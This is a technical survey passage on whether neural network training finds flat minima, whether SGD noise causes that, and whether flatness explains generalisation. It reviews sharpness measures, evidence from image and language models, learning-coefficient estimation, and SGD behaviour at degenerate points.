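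As a more direct test, Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, and one could compare it with the volume of the final neighbourhood. Mingard and colleagues estimated the same probability from a million training runs, which would take too much computation for a language model.

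## Evidence from flatness and degeneracy measured in trained networks

Curvature around a trained network is much easier to measure than volume, and researchers have compared it with test error for almost thirty years. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima should predict well, because a network that tolerates imprecise weights takes less information to describe. The idea drew wide attention after Keskar and colleagues (2016) found that large training batches led to sharper minima and higher test error than small batches did.

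Three claims need separate evidence: that training finds flat minima, that noise is the cause, and that flatness is why networks generalise. A simple explanation combines them. Small batches give noisier gradients, the noise drives the weights out of sharp valleys, and the network predicts better because the weights settle in flat ones.

### The rescaling objection

In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) raises the curvature from 2 to 10,000 without changing any prediction. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between layers, so any good ReLU network has arbitrarily sharp copies that predict equally well. Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised this as a general objection to explaining good generalization by flatness.

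Kwon and colleagues (2021) responded with *adaptive sharpness*, which measures how much the loss can rise when each weight is displaced in proportion to its size. If u becomes u(1 + a) and v becomes v(1 + b) at a point where uv = 1, the loss becomes ((1 + a)(1 + b) − 1)²/2. This depends only on a and b, so all points on the hyperbola are equally sharp by this measure.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that adaptive sharpness is unchanged by the usual rescalings of weights in ResNets and transformers. It still depends on the scale of the logits, because scaling up the logits of a correct classifier sends both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero. The paper therefore also measures sharpness after dividing the logits by their standard deviation.

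Dinh's objection shows that raw curvature isn't a property of the function a network computes. It doesn't show that training ends at points where the weights are badly scaled, and weight decay pulls the weights away from such points.

### Does training find flat minima?

Training ends in flatter regions under some settings than others. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that sharpness depends on the ratio of the learning rate η to the batch size. In the simplest model of SGD, the temperature ησ²/2 is proportional to the same ratio, because the noise variance σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that image networks trained at higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially when they compared networks trained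 with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

These comparisons are relative, so they don't show that SGD reaches the flattest minima available. The entropic methods of Pittorino and colleagues reached flatter minima than SGD did. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that standard vision transformers converge to very sharp minima. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), adding weight decay, data augmentation or even sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often leads to sharper minima, sometimes with better test accuracy.

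The claim is well supported as a comparison, in that large steps and small batches lead to flatter minima than small steps and large batches, but it is weak as a general description of where training ends.

### Is noise the cause?

A larger batch reduces the number of steps per pass through the data as well as the noise. With 50,000 images, a batch of 128 gives 391 steps per pass, and a full batch gives one. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) closed the gap in test accuracy between small and large batches by giving large-batch runs more steps and adjusting their normalisation layers. But Smith, Elsen and De (2020), who tuned the learning rate for each batch size, found that small batches still gave higher test accuracy than very large ones after the same number of steps, even when the large batches reached a lower training loss.

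In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using full batches instead of minibatches. With ordinary settings, it reached a test accuracy of about 75%. With more steps, limits on gradient size and a penalty on squared gradients, it reached about 95.7%, the same as SGD.

The experiment shows that good test accuracy doesn't require random steps. The average effect of minibatch noise on the weights may still matter, because the penalty resembles the gradient term in the effective loss of SGD and so has a similar effect without randomness.

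MacDonald and Vidal proved that large steps can also produce flatness without noise. A correlation between learning rate and flatness is therefore not evidence for an effect of noise unless the experiment separates noise from step size.

When every training example is new, noise has less to select among, because there is no fixed training set that the network could fit perfectly in many different ways. Each minibatch gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected test loss. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas et al., 2023) studied this case with image and language data and found that small batches did not lead to better solutions. Their only benefit was that each step takes less computation. Pretraining of language models is close to this case, because most of the text appears only once or a few times.

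Noise can still affect how well an optimiser lowers the loss. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD can compete with Adam on language models the size of GPT-2 if the batches are small and the momentum and gradient clipping are carefully tuned. The paper attributes the effect of batch size to gradient noise, but this concerns how quickly and how well SGD lowers the loss, not which of many perfect fits it reaches.

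Noise is one cause of flatness, but it is not necessary for good test accuracy in the image experiments. The evidence that noise selects better solutions is strongest when training passes many times over a limited dataset.

### Does flatness predict test error?

If flatness were the reason networks generalise, flatter networks should usually have lower test error. In the largest early comparison, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 small image networks and tested over 40 measures, and those based on sharpness predicted generalisation best. However, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) criticised the method because its averages could hide settings in which a measure failed.

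Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models and tasks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of models that two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank the opposite way. A value of 0.30 means that the two measures agree on 65% of pairs, and zero means that they agree on half.

| Models | Number | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
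|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered or unusual images |
| BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of sharpness |
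| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | −0.68 without normalised logits |

The BERT models differed only in their random seed, so differences in learning rate or data augmentation could not affect the comparison. Their error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness barely predicted which models would do well. For the CIFAR-10 comparison, the team kept only networks with at most 1% training error, to ensure they were close to a minimum. Sharpness predicted test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but the correlation broke down across networks trained with different kinds of augmentation.

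The learning rate explains some of the cases where flatter models don't generalize better. A higher rate gives lower sharpness, which correlates with lower test error when a ResNet is trained from scratch. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a high rate also damages the features it learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter models do worse on unusual images.

The right definition of sharpness also depends on the task. In a diagonal linear network, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, suitable scaling makes the average adaptive sharpness equal to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and the worst-case sharpness equal to the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0) score 1 on both, while (0.6, 0.6) scores 1.2 on the average and 0.6 on the worst case, so (1, 0) is flatter by the first definition and (0.6, 0.6) is flatter by the second. If the true function uses few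 inputs, the average predicts test loss better. In 200 such networks with 90% of the true coefficients equal to zero, its correlation with test loss was about 0.8.

### Larger neighbourhoods and language models

In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that sharpness gave better results when combined with a measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights. They compared pairs of image networks in which one was lower on both measures, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

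For a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, curvature at the minimum combined with weight size failed on 49.5% of the pairs. Averaging the rise in loss after randomly displacing each weight by about half its size lowered the failure rate to 3.4%. For a similar VGG-13 network, the same change lowered it from 61% to 3%. The distance over which sharpness was measured mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue.

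This supports the idea that robustness to large changes in the weights predicts good test loss. It gives little support to the theory that small noise selects such networks, because small noise responds to curvature close to the minimum, where the measure failed. The best complexity measure was the size of the centred logits, which doesn't depend on how the weights represent the function. It may have succeeded partly because larger logits make wrong answers more confident, which raises the test loss even if the number of errors stays the same. The measures that worked best elsewhere had a failure rate of about 31% on one architecture, a WideResNet without normalisation.

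The entropy of Langevin noise favours minima with a small log det(H). *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports correlations between log det(H) and the generalisation gap from −0.20 to −0.61 across six image tasks, so the minima that the entropy term would favour tended to have larger gaps. Estimates of log det(H) are sensitive to error because the logarithm gives great weight to eigenvalues near zero, which are hard to measure.

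Evidence from language models is thinner, and mostly unfavourable to simple flatness:

- Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia text. They varied the learning rate and batch size over 25 settings for SGD and 25 for SGD with momentum, and added weight decay for a grid of 36 settings with AdamW. The usual sharpness was unreliable, and with AdamW it had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss. A measure that uses the whole Hessian spectrum to estimate how many dimensions the weights keep wandering through did better.
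- In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, plain SAM gave a 24-million-weight model the lowest largest eigenvalue of any method tested, but a worse validation loss than AdamW.

Measuring the largest eigenvalue exactly is infeasible for models with billions of weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) instead uses the effect of small perturbations as a proxy, which closely tracked the true value during the pretraining of a 14-million-weight model.

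When training data is scarce, the minima that generalize best can occupy smaller regions than those that generalize worse. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, all of which had low loss on the 1% subset. The network trained on all the data predicted best but occupied a much smaller region of the subset's loss landscape, which helps explain why training on the subset never found a similar network. With more data, the regions around poor solutions shrink or disappear, so the region around the good solution becomes relatively large.

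The claim that flatness is why networks generalise is therefore the least supported of the three. Flatness predicts test performance in some families of image networks, and predicts it better when measured over large neighbourhoods, but the relation can vanish or reverse when the data, architecture or optimiser changes. Theory doesn't require flatness alone to predict test performance either. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a bound on test error in which sharpness is only one of several terms.

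### Estimating the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient κ distinguishes a direction in which the loss is constant from one in which it rises like x⁴, whereas curvature is zero at the minimum in both. By the volume law, the Gibbs mass near a minimum is proportional to β^(−κ), up to logarithmic factors, where β = 1/T. The average loss above the minimum is minus the derivative of the log of this mass with respect to β, which is κT, so κ is this average divided by T. A quadratic direction contributes ½ to κ, and a direction in which the loss rises like x⁴ contributes ¼.

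For a trained network with weights w*, the estimate is

κ̂ = (E[L(w)] − L(w*)) / T.

The average is over weights w that a Langevin sampler draws near w*, usually with minibatch gradients to save computation. The sampler's target density is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where the γ term penalizes distance from w* so that the sampler is less likely to move to a different solution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives this formula for transformers, with 1/T written as the sample size times an adjustable factor.

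The leash affects the answer. A direction with curvature h contributes

½ · h/(h + γT).

If γT = 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.495 to the estimate and one with curvature 0.0001 adds 0.005. The estimate counts the directions with curvature above about γT, so changing γ or T can change the result for the same network.

*From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, for which the exact κ is known. Samplers that adapt their step size to each weight were the most accurate. Ordinary trained networks have no known exact value to check against. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes exact values for models with two parameters, and notes that the sampling method has no guarantee of convergence and can take a lot of work to calibrate. Sampler settings vary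 widely even between toy experiments. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size ranged from 0.0005 to 0.003 and the number of steps from 400 to 2,000.

### Learning coefficients over training

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate while small transformers trained. In two-layer models, plateaus in the estimate marked the boundaries between stages of learning, such as those in which the models learned to use earlier parts of their input to predict later ones. Wang and colleagues restricted the sampler to the weights of one attention head at a time, which let them distinguish heads with different roles. Others have since applied related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. These results suggest that the estimate responds to changes in what a network computes. They don't show that training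 favors solutions with a low κ, which would require comparing the solutions it reached with others it could have reached.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked the estimator on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, at all 154 of its public training checkpoints. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They found that the sampler does not stay near the trained network:

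- With standard settings, it moved the weights by about three times their typical size or more, and none of the 48 runs ended where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged.
- In most of these tests, the minibatch gradients also trained the model on the test strings. The average loss fell below its starting value, and the estimate of κ came out negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.
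- A leash strong enough to keep the weights close, with γ at about 700,000, overwhelmed the loss, so the samples reflected only the leash.

A sweep with much weaker loss gradients had another problem. At the final checkpoint, the sampler raised the whole model's loss from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. If the sampler always raises the loss to about this level, the estimate is little more than a constant minus the model's own loss. Across all checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of about −0.99 with the loss. The whole-model estimate followed this pattern much less closely after step 2,000, and estimates for single components contained some information beyond the loss.

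Ji and colleagues therefore drew much smaller random displacements and kept only those that preserved the predictions. Over these displacements the loss was almost exactly quadratic. In the settings where they tested temperatures low enough that the estimate stopped growing in proportion to 1/T, higher-order terms made up about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate never settled on one value, since it grew about fourfold for each tenfold drop in γT. At this scale it is effectively a count of directions whose curvature exceeds an adjustable threshold, which is useful but is not the κ of the zero-noise limit.

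The component estimates were somewhat related to function. At the final checkpoint, their rank correlation with the effect of deleting each of the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks was 0.64, but it was only 0.16 on natural text with brackets. During training, the summed curvature of the components fell by a median factor of 9.4 and rose again late, so this model did not move steadily towards flatter weights.

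The estimate also loses its intended meaning away from a local minimum, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out in extending it to reinforcement learning. Training of large language models usually stops before it reaches a local minimum.

### Why SGD can stick at degenerate points

Even a perfect measurement of κ would not tell us where SGD ends up, because SGD can stay at degenerate points that a Bayesian posterior would leave. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* traces this to the noise. Take a model with output p(w)x, where the correct output is zero and the targets contain random errors ε. The gradient on one example is

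(p(w)x − ε) · x · p′(w).

At a minimum p(w) is zero, so the size of the SGD kicks is proportional to p′(w) and the curvature to p′(w)². The kicks persist at the minimum if p(w) = w, but if p(w) = w², then p′(0) = 0 and both the kicks and the curvature vanish there. Langevin noise would keep moving the weights in such a direction, but SGD noise stops even though the targets are noisy.

Two experiments compare where SGD ends up with where the posterior concentrates. The first uses the loss (x² + y²)²x², whose minima form the line x = 0 and whose posterior concentrates at the origin. The loss curves across the rest of the line, so noise pushes SGD off it, and the gradient then moves SGD slightly towards the origin each time. The runs zigzagged along the line to the origin, slowing as they approached. In the second experiment, the posterior again concentrated at the origin, but the loss rose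 only like x⁴ across the line, so the noise died out there. The runs stopped near the line and stayed at the same distance from the origin, although no barrier blocked them.

SGD thus stays at points of intermediate degeneracy longer than the Bayesian account predicts. Hennick and De Baerdemacker allow for this kind of slowdown by including limits on which nearby weights SGD can reach in their modified posterior. SGD can also leave sharp minima quickly. In a one-weight loss with a sharp and a degenerate minimum, the share of runs still in the sharp one fell exponentially with time when the learning rate was high enough. The sharpness of the starting minimum affected escape more than the height of the barrier did.

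The demonstrations use one or two weights, synthetic data and models that are linear in their inputs. The link between noise and curvature is less certain for networks with ReLU units. A large network also has many directions across its zero-loss set, and a few curved ones may be enough to keep the weights moving, as happened in the first experiment.
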